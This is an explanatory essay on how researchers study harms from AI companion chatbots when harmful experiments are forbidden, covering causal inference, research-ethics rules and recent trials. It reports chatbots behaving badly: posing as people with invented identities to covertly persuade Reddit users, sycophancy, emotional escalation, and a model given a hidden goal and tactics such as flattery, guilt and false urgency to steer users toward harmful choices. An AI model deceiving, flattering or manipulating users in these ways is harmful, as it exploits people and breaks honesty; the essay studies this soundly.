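# Studying AI harms to people when controlled experiments are ethically forbidden

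## Why can't researchers simply run a trial, and what would a trial have shown?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. As these chatbots have spread, parents, clinicians and legislators have asked whether they harm some of their users. There is also growing concern about chatbots that change what people believe or buy. Researchers would normally answer such questions with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who receives the exposure. They can't ethically do this for serious harms, because it would mean making people ill to find out whether a product causes the illness. Instead, they use mild experiments, sudden changes to products and laws, usage records, long-running surveys and individual cases. Much of the dispute in the field is about how much researchers can conclude from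 these.

In a hypothetical case, a lonely fifteen-year-old girl installs a companion app in September. By December she talks to it for four hours a day, has left the only club she belonged to, and has begun to cut herself. Her parents blame the app. The school counsellor thinks she was already getting worse in August and that the app was the only company she had left. Both explanations fit everything anyone saw. To choose between them, we would need to know how the same girl would have fared that autumn without the app, which nobody can observe.

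### The harms, and how many people might meet them

Her case involves two of the harms at issue. One is dependence, where a person wants to cut down but can't, and the isolation that follows when time with the chatbot replaces time with people. The other is self-harm, including suicide. A chatbot companion might also worsen a mental illness, for instance by agreeing with a delusion, or manipulate its user. Manipulation is a form of persuasion that changes beliefs or choices by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by good arguments. It is hardest to study when it is covert, and it matters most when it affects people's savings or political beliefs.

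Many people could be exposed to these harms. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

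### What nobody can observe

The autumn without the app is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the exposure. Knox and colleagues define harm using two counterfactuals, one in which the companion does not exist and one in which its makers designed it more responsibly. A person has been harmed if she is worse off overall than she would have been in either. The choice of comparison can change the answer. A companion that expresses jealousy and discourages its user from seeing friends might leave a very isolated girl no worse off than having no companion, but worse off than having one that encouraged her to see them. Testing the first comparison requires a trial of use against no use, while testing the second requires a trial of one design against another.

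Some notation helps here. Write Y₁ for a person's loneliness in December if she uses a companion and Y₀ for her loneliness in December if she does not. The effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀, and since she either used the app or did not, one of the two numbers is always missing. Researchers therefore compare groups, and the comparison splits into two parts:

(average Y₁ of users) − (average Y₀ of non-users) = (average effect on users) + (average Y₀ of users − average Y₀ of non-users)

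The last bracket is the difference that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had ever opened the app. If this difference is zero, the raw comparison gives the effect, but it is rarely zero.

Confounding is the most familiar reason. A third factor drives both the use and the outcome, so the use appears to cause the outcome. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. The chatbots may have made them lonely, but lonely people also look for company, so the survey could have produced the same figure even if the chatbots had no effect.

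In reverse causation, the outcome causes the exposure. Suppose the girl's depression deepens in November for reasons unrelated to the app. She stops going out and talks to the app more because it is there. A researcher who plots her hours of use against her symptoms would see them rise together and could mistake the app for the cause.

Selection concerns who ends up in the data. A researcher who recruits from an online forum for AI companion enthusiasts will mostly meet contented users, because those who had a bad time have left. One who recruits from a psychiatric clinic will mostly meet unhappy ones. Both could report honestly on everyone they interviewed and still be wrong about users in general.

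Random assignment deals with these problems in one step. The researcher recruits a pool of people, measures them, and flips a coin to decide who gets the companion. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on who was lonely, whose parents were divorcing or who carried a risk that no questionnaire covers, the average Y₀ differs between the groups only by chance, and that difference shrinks as the groups grow. Statistical adjustment cannot guarantee this balance for factors nobody thought to measure. Assignment also comes before the outcome, which rules out reverse causation. The participants may still differ from the public because of how they were selected into the pool, but this doesn't make the two groups differ from each other. The main weakness comes later, if the people who fare worst in one group leave the study. Careful analysts therefore compare everyone by assigned group, whether or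 not they stuck to it.

A trial of a thousand lonely teenagers would have shown how much the app raised or lowered self-harm on average, but not whether it hurt this girl. The average effect could also be near zero if the app helped most users a little and badly harmed a few, and only a trial large enough to examine those few separately would reveal this.

### Getting part of the way without a coin

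Even when researchers haven't assigned a treatment, four numbers can provide some of the evidence a trial would. In an invented example, a survey measures loneliness in September and again in December, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

| | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Non-users | 18 | 21 | +3 |

In December, users are 5 points lonelier than non-users, and their own loneliness has risen by 6 points. The first figure overstates the effect of use if users were lonelier to begin with, and the second does if winter makes everybody lonelier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 points.

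The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the companion, users' loneliness would have risen from 20 to 23, the same 3-point increase as everyone else's. That 23 is the missing counterfactual, which nobody observed. It splits the December gap of 5 into an effect of 3 (26 − 23) and a difference of 2 (23 − 21) that already existed in September. If many users had just changed schools and would have reached 25 anyway, the true effect is 1. If they downloaded the app at their lowest point and would have recovered to 19 without it, the true effect is 7, and the estimate misses more than half of it. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the exposure began. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the event that drove somebody to the app, such as a break-up or a bereavement, may have happened the same week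 they started using it.

A three-point difference on an unfamiliar scale is hard to interpret, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread between people. If that spread is 10 points, the effect is 0.3 SD, and a study that uses a different questionnaire can report its result in the same unit. By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least as large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Significance also depends on the number of participants, so a trivial effect can be significant in a large study, while a serious one can fail to reach significance in a small study. A meta-analysis pools the estimates of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones, which reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove any confounding that the studies share.

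### The rules, and the studies they stop

The modern rules began with the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that it be obtained without deceit and with every reasonably foreseeable hazard disclosed. The fifth of its ten points forbids any experiment that researchers have prior reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, with a possible exception for doctors who experiment on themselves. The tenth requires the scientist to stop if continuing seems likely to injure the subject. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot drives vulnerable people to suicide would violate the fifth point by assigning such people to use it, and stronger evidence for her suspicion would make the violation clearer.

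American rules on research with human subjects took their present shape after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men to follow the course of syphilis. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and its conclusions, the Belmont Report of 1979, appear in full on the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, limit risks to those the research needs, and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. Justice requires them to distribute the burden of research fairly, choosing adults before children and never choosing people merely because they are easy to recruit or manipulate. The report acknowledges that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that learning this may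 itself expose people to risk.

Federal agencies turned these principles into regulation in 1991 as the Common Rule. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that the rule covers research with federal support and requires an institutional review board, a committee at the researcher's institution, to approve each study beforehand. A key term in the rule is "minimal risk". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a study has minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or more severe than what people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

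University of Washington's *Minimal Risk* compares a study's risks with those in the daily life of the general population, not of the group being studied. The university's researchers therefore can't justify a fifth hour a day with an AI companion on the grounds that a teenager already spends four. University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* excludes any project that causes or tries to cause a lasting and significant negative change in someone's behaviour, including their attitudes to themselves and others. A study that sets out to make people dependent on a chatbot, in order to learn how dependence forms, cannot meet that definition.

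For adults, though, a board may approve more than minimal risk if the researcher has kept risks as low as a sound design allows and if they are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. An adult can therefore agree to several weeks of ordinary companion use even if it might make her somewhat lonelier. The limits for children are stricter. When a study funded by the department offers the child no prospect of direct benefit, the risk may be only a minor increase over minimal, the experience must resemble what the child already meets in life, and the study must promise knowledge of vital importance about the child's own disorder or condition. As a rule, both parents must give permission, and the child must also agree if old enough. *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, in the government's online eCFR, carried the same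 limits in June 2026. A trial that assigned teenagers to heavy companion use to see whether they got worse would exceed the permitted risk. It would probably also fail the requirement to study the child's own disorder or condition, since a healthy teenager has none.

There are two exceptions. The Secretary of the department can approve an exceptional study after consulting experts and the public. More practically, a board may accept greater risk when the child stands to benefit directly, provided that the benefit justifies the risk and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives. A board might therefore approve a trial of an AI companion as a remedy for loneliness, even though it would reject a trial designed to look for harm, and the researchers could record any harm as a side effect. But such a trial would use a carefully designed product under close supervision, so it would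 be a poor guide to how an ordinary app affects a child who uses it alone.

The consent requirement is the main obstacle to studying covert manipulation, because a person who knows that a chatbot is about to manipulate her will behave differently. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information on three conditions: the study cannot work otherwise, any undisclosed risks to subjects are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief them afterwards. The Common Rule also exempts brief, harmless tasks with consenting adults from most of its requirements, even when the researcher misleads them, if they agreed beforehand that this might happen. These rules leave room for a laboratory game with small sums of money, but not for talking an unwitting person out of her savings.

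Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* describes an experiment run without participants' consent. Researchers, reportedly from the University of Zurich, had language models pose as ordinary members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The models invented personal histories, including those of a Black man and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented. They informed the moderators only afterwards, arguing that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the topic was of high societal importance and that the bot did little harm. Trott replies that if covert AI persuasion is dangerous enough to justify breaking the rules, it is odd to assume that this instance of it was harmless. A university review board had apparently approved the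 study, so how well the rules protect people depends a good deal on who applies them.

The rules also depend on who pays for the research. A company that uses its own money to test its companion chatbot on its users falls outside the Common Rule unless some other law or contract brings it in. It may therefore be free to vary how clingy the chatbot is across a very large number of accounts, while a university psychologist needs a committee's approval to try the same thing on sixty students. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that developers routinely study language models under real-world conditions, that this research has had little ethical scrutiny, and that absent or imperfect governance makes its moral problems worse.

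Medicine adds a further condition, equipoise. *Evidence-based uncertainty* (Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) defines it as genuine, rational uncertainty about which of two or more interventions is better, and holds that randomization is defensible only while that uncertainty lasts. If the investigator must be personally undecided, hardly any trial can start or finish, because a hunch or the first few results will end the indecision. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman therefore proposed "clinical equipoise" in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). It exists as long as the expert community honestly disagrees, whatever the investigator privately believes. The trial must also be good enough that its result could end the disagreement.

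By Freedman's standard, a trial of moderate companion use among lonely adults looks acceptable, because informed people disagree about whether it would help or hurt. A trial of a companion that makes users feel guilty whenever they log off looks unacceptable, because nobody thinks the guilt might be good for them and the best they can hope for is to be no worse off. Freedman was writing about doctors, who owe their patients the best known treatment, and a psychologist running a one-hour experiment owes her volunteers less. But under Freedman's standard, a trial to confirm a suspected hazard becomes harder to justify as evidence of the hazard grows.

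### What may be randomized, harm by harm

Applied to the harms above, the rules give roughly this sorting. The borders are a matter of judgement, and boards will draw them differently.

| Harm | What chance may decide | Main obstacle to more |
|---|---|---|
| A shifted opinion, or a bad choice with a small sum | A mild form: one session with consenting adults and an explanation afterwards | Consent |
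| Some added loneliness or low mood | A mild form: weeks of ordinary use by adults at low risk | Minimal risk, for children |
| Dependence and isolation in heavy users | Removal only: who stops for a while | Nobody may set out to create dependence |
| Worsening depression in people who already use a companion | Removal only, with clinical monitoring | Equipoise, beneficence |
| Psychosis, self-harm, suicide | Nothing | The Nuremberg Code's fifth point |
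| Covert manipulation that costs people savings or deeply held beliefs | Nothing | Consent and risk together |

Ethics rules can permit a removal trial because the researcher takes away a suspected hazard that people had already chosen. In such a trial, called a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly choose which existing users stop for a time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 625 active ChatGPT users. But stopping doesn't simply reverse the effects of use. A girl who lost her friends over a year of heavy use will not have them back after two weeks without the app, so a removal trial can find no effect even where the app did the damage. The people who volunteer to stop are also probably those who find it easiest. And a user in crisis may have only the companion to talk to. Taking it away is then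 itself a risk that a review board has to weigh, and she falls in the lower rows of the table, where random assignment is not allowed.

Suicide research offers a precedent for those rows. The American Association of Suicidology has argued that scientists can show harm without randomized trials, particularly where the experiment itself would raise the risk of suicide. Its example is conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation. The association says that randomly assigning teenagers to the therapy would violate the research ethics of every discipline. It relies instead on a systematic review and on observational studies that found a higher suicide risk among young people forced into it. The argument also applies to AI companions, but most users choose to open the app, many because they already feel bad. An observational study therefore has to separate the effect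 of the chatbot from the effect of the distress that led people to it.

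## What can still be randomized without exposing people to serious harm?

For milder harms, such as some added loneliness or low mood, researchers can still run randomized trials on consenting adults. The four main options are to ask people to spend a few minutes a day with a chatbot, encourage people to use one without requiring it, pay existing users to stop for a while, or give everyone a chatbot but randomly give some people a safer version. The results so far seem to conflict. In some trials, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot, but in the largest, people asked to talk to one every day ended the month lonelier than people who had carried on as usual.

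### A few minutes a day

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, participants spent 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among those who talked to the chatbot or to a person, and rose by 5 among those who did nothing. Another experiment suggests that the chatbot's caring manner matters. Loneliness fell by almost 9 points after a chat with a companion, by 2 with a businesslike assistant, and not at all with a bot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

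The same team also followed two groups of people for a week. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while the other only answered the loneliness questions, which took about a minute and a half. The chatbot users' average loneliness score was 37 before a conversation and 31 after it. Their loneliness fell by only about a point a day over the week, so the relief from each conversation had mostly worn off by the next day. Loneliness fell at least as fast in the group without a chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. The comparison also favoured the chatbot, because its users gave their scores straight after a conversation and the others gave theirs at no particular moment.

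Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, recruited 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either chatted with Sam, a bot designed to listen and check in like a caring friend, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. On day 15, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely than at the start, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Chatting with Sam eased loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. The researchers caution that they haven't shown chatbots to be harmful. First-year students also have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated pensioner.

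In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular commercial companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Giving the comparison group a daily task matters because a routine, a payment and regular questions from researchers might themselves change how people feel.

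In the most cited trial of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial can compare voices and topics but can't show the effect of using a chatbot rather than not using one.

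In their first version, the researchers reported that people in the voice groups ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for minutes of daily use. But the voices affected how long people used the chatbot, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If an appealing voice keeps ordinary users talking for six minutes, while only unusually keen users type for that long, then comparing six-minute talkers with six-minute typists compares two different kinds of people. The adjustment then undoes the balance that random assignment created. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

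The revised paper instead emphasizes that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day. Their average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, but not for anything that happened during it, such as a break-up.

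### Inviting people to use a chatbot

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who receives an invitation or a nudge, and each person is free to ignore it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran the largest such trial so far in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while the other half carried on as usual. They called the treatment a nudge when they registered the trial as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). The final sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

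Fréget and colleagues had predicted beforehand that talking might either help people work through their worries or keep them dwelling on them. The results fit the second prediction. The invited group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone, even though they found the conversations pleasant. According to the analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers expected to be able to detect an effect as small as 0.06 SD with 8,000 people completing the trial.

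An encouragement trial directly measures the effect of the invitation. Many invited people never take it up, so the effect of actually using a chatbot is larger. Under certain assumptions, a simple division recovers it:

effect on those who comply = difference in outcome ÷ difference in uptake

In an invented example, 60% of invited people and 10% of uninvited people talk to a chatbot every day, and the invited group ends up 0.05 SD lonelier. This implies that 10% of people would use the chatbot daily without an invitation, and 40% wouldn't even with one. Randomization spreads both kinds of people evenly between the groups, and the invitation changes nothing for them, so the whole 0.05 SD must come from the remaining 50%, whose behaviour the invitation changed. The effect on them is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 SD.

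The division works only if chance decides who is invited and the invitation raises uptake. The invitation must affect loneliness only by getting people to use a chatbot, and it must not put anyone off using one. One person's invitation must not affect another person's loneliness. Even then, the answer applies only to people who would use a chatbot if invited but not otherwise. It leaves out the 10% who would have used one anyway, who probably include most of the heavy users parents and clinicians worry about.

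The French trial probably strains the assumption that the invitation affects people only through their use of the chatbot. It asked people to talk about their feelings, goals and concerns every day, which might make them brood even on days when they don't open the chatbot. A comparison group that wrote a diary about the same concerns would have separated the effect of the chatbot from that of brooding. Participants also reported their own uptake. If they exaggerated it, and the true gap in the example was 25 points instead of 50, the effect on those who complied would be 0.20 SD. The plan's main analysis avoids both problems by comparing everyone according to their assigned group, but it measures the effect of the invitation, not of chatbot use.

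Participants knew which group they were in, which is hard to avoid in any trial that compares use with no use. Someone who has read that chatbots make people lonely may rate herself lonelier after a month of talking to one. The number of dinners eaten alone is less open to this bias than ratings of feelings, but it was also self-reported.

### Taking AI away

Deactivation experiments are becoming more useful because fewer people have never used a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent during the ban. They gave the comparison group a one-day ban so that everyone would give something up, which reduces the influence of expectations but does not eliminate it.

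Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt more supported. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. In written answers, some said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

This trial did not test companionship, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A confidant is harder to replace than a research assistant, since a person who loses the assistant can ask a colleague for help.

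The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, but reweighting the analysis to account for these unequal losses gave similar results. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that plan implies, but a result of 0.10 SD from a trial of this size needs replication.

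Two weeks after the ban ended, people who had stopped using AI for a fortnight were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 SD among the 442 who answered. If removing AI simply reversed the effects of exposure, the difference should have faded as people went back to using it. Perhaps the break started habits that outlasted it, such as lunch with a colleague. Exposure trials are limited in another way, because they mostly observe the first weeks, while the chatbot is still a novelty.

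### Giving everyone a chatbot and varying its design

A trial that adds protection to normal use is easier to justify, because nobody is worse off than they would have been outside the study. Participants keep the product they already have, and researchers randomly assign some of them to also get a protection, such as reminders to take a break or a chatbot that flatters less. The trial also tests the second comparison that Knox and colleagues use to define harm, between a companion as it is and one that its makers designed more responsibly. The closest trials so far use research chatbots instead of people's own accounts.

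One example is a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers divided 1,364 American adults between a sycophantic chatbot (one that tells users they are right), a neutral one, one that challenged its users, and no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations about personal problems. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. To make the neutral one, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from its replies. A company could add a similar step as a safeguard.

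Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They did not spend less time with other people. Participants didn't know which version they had, so expectations are a weaker explanation here than in the French trial. But satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. On one of the main outcomes, whether participants felt understood by other people, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had also chosen topics where flattery was likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship. In a separate experiment, 55% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three, so many users might turn such a safeguard off if they could.

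Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They added a "steering vector" to the numbers a language model computes while producing a reply. Increasing the vector's strength made the model's replies warmer and more personal, and decreasing it made them colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

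People with the warmer versions were 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.05. That rules out all but a very small average difference between warm and cold chatbots over a month, but it doesn't show that either is harmless compared with no chatbot. Participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, so a one-session experiment would have overstated their appeal.

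Kirk's team also looked for people who grew sadder about parting with the chatbot while liking it less, which they interpret as a sign of dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, and the team estimates that a warm version causes one extra case for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. I would give the averages more weight, because this pattern rests on changes in a few ratings over four weeks, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

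Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned what people talked about. After the month, those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those who discussed British policy. The researchers then compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to a chatbot only once. The personal group was no worse off than these people, while the policy group was better off, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from discussing personal matters. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

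Safety precautions can also limit what a trial tests. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had chatbots give 992 people relationship advice over five days, with or without access to personal information about them. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the Google DeepMind team instructed every version not to. This made the trial safer for participants, but it meant the trial could not show how such escalation affects people.

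### Why the answers differ

| Trial | Comparison | Time of measurement | Result for the first-named group |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, chatbot | Short daily survey | Right after each chat, for a week | Less lonely |
| Li and colleagues, chatbot | One-sentence journal | After two weeks | No difference in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano, chatbot | Word games | Over three weeks | No difference in social health |
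| Fréget and colleagues, invitation | Life as usual | After four weeks | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues, 14 days without AI | One day without AI | During the two weeks | Less lonely |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbot | Cold chatbot | After four weeks | No difference in emotional or social health |

Much of the conflict between the favourable results and the rest comes from when outcomes were measured. A conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour but leave them just as lonely two weeks later, which is roughly what the trial with Sam found. The comparison group also matters. A trial comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one can find no difference even if both do harm, and inviting people to discuss their worries can look bad compared with ordinary life but no worse than having them keep a diary.

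The trials also differ in sensitivity. With about a hundred people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 SD, or a somewhat smaller one if they adjust for starting scores. The small trials with Sam and Replika could therefore have missed an effect as small as the French trial could detect. The results are compatible with brief relief and, for the average adult, little lasting benefit or a small harm. They don't cover years of use, children, or people in crisis.

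### When the harm is rare

None of these trials could detect a change in suicide or psychosis, and ethics is only part of the reason. Suppose a severe event happens to 1 in 10,000 people over the study period, and researchers want to know whether a product raises this to 2 in 10,000. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of people needed in each group is

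n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so n is about 235,000. The whole trial needs 470,000 people, among whom researchers would expect about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. In the French trial, they would have expected about one event in the invited half and fewer than one in the rest.

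A trial of a safeguard that halves the rate, from 2 in 10,000 to 1, needs as many people, even though a review board might easily approve it. If only half the people in the treatment group get the exposure, the rate there rises only to 1.5 in 10,000, and each group needs about 780,000 people. Researchers would also have to find out who was harmed, and people who die or enter hospital don't answer surveys.

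### Experiments on people who don't know about them

Companies with very large user bases can reach such numbers. In January 2012, Facebook ran a week-long experiment on 689,003 users. Its data scientist Adam Kramer, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook withheld a share of the posts containing positive words from some users' news feeds, and a share of those containing negative words from others'. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, a difference of about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 SD.

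None of those users had knowingly agreed to take part. Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the project because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. After the public outcry, the journal *PNAS* published an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

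The bioethicist Michelle Meyer partly defended the experiment. She argued that Facebook already decided which posts people saw, and that testing was better than guessing because nobody knew whether cheerful or gloomy feeds were worse for them. She also warned that outrage would lead companies to keep their results secret. These are good reasons to run tests, but weaker reasons to run them without telling anybody. A tiny average effect doesn't show that no one was hurt, and Facebook neither screened out people with depression nor checked on them afterwards.

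Companies routinely run such comparisons as A/B tests, in which chance decides which version of a product each user sees and the company compares what users do next. Most of these tests fall outside the Common Rule because they are privately funded. The rule also covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company can say that it only wanted to improve its app. A university scientist who later analyses the data without being able to identify anyone may not count as doing research on human subjects.

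One exception is a 2002 Maryland law that extends the Common Rule to research on people in that state, whoever funds it. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that Facebook had broken this law. Companies can also choose to follow similar rules. Fang and colleagues had approval from a review board. Akbulut and colleagues had approval from an internal board, told participants afterwards which group they had been in, and let them withdraw their data. Other tests are still subject to privacy and consumer law, but these laws don't generally require an independent committee to weigh the risks beforehand.

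The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum shows that academic review can also fail. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were generic, and others were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from past posts. The forum lets people mark a comment that has changed their mind, and the accounts earned more than a hundred of these marks. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That comparison was not randomized, because the experiment randomized only which kind of AI comment a post received.

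The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they said they would have refused permission and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the ethics committee. According to the university, the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

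The researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined the study. The moderators answered that OpenAI had already used the same forum to measure persuasion without deceiving its members. OpenAI took old posts, had its models write replies, and asked human evaluators how persuasive the replies were. That method can't show whether a covert argument changes the mind of someone who holds the opinion being challenged, but it doesn't expose anyone to covert arguments.

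## What can short laboratory stand-ins show about persuasion and manipulation?

A laboratory experiment can come closer to covert persuasion than OpenAI's evaluators did, as long as the choice at stake is harmless. For example, a chatbot can steer volunteers towards the wrong fitness tracker instead of a ruinous investment. An analogue task like this is a short, low-risk substitute for a forbidden outcome. It is useful if both outcomes share a mechanism, such as people's tendency to trust a helpful-sounding adviser without asking whose interests it serves.

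Researchers start with the harm and the mechanism they suspect behind it, then look for a low-stakes decision that the same mechanism could influence. Volunteers consent after being told only the general purpose of the study, and some are randomly assigned to talk to a manipulative chatbot. Researchers debrief them afterwards to correct any false beliefs the study planted. Randomization supports the conclusion that the chatbot changed their decisions, but not that a similar chatbot could persuade someone to empty a savings account. That depends on whether the same mechanism operates in both cases.

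### One task from recruitment to debriefing

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recruited adults through the Chinese app WeChat and Prolific, a British website where people take part in studies for pay. They turned away anyone with a current physical or mental illness, because the task might distress them. Volunteers answered questionnaires about their personality, self-esteem and social support. The researchers told them the study was about personalized AI help with decisions. The study took about an hour and paid about £8.

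Each person worked through three scenarios, either all about shopping or all about emotional problems. In one shopping scenario, an imaginary user wants a fitness tracker within a budget and has four to choose from. One suits the user's needs. Another looks like a scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and availability only by pre-order. A third is over budget and has features the user didn't ask for, and the last is cheap at first but requires a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, the best option is to tackle the problem, and the harmful ones are to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

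Participants rated the four options out of ten, exchanged at least ten turns with a chatbot, and rated the options again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and came in three versions. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal, scored at 100 points for moving the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. At the end, the researchers revealed the study's true aim, explained which option was best in each scenario and why the others might do harm, and invited anyone who felt worse to contact them.

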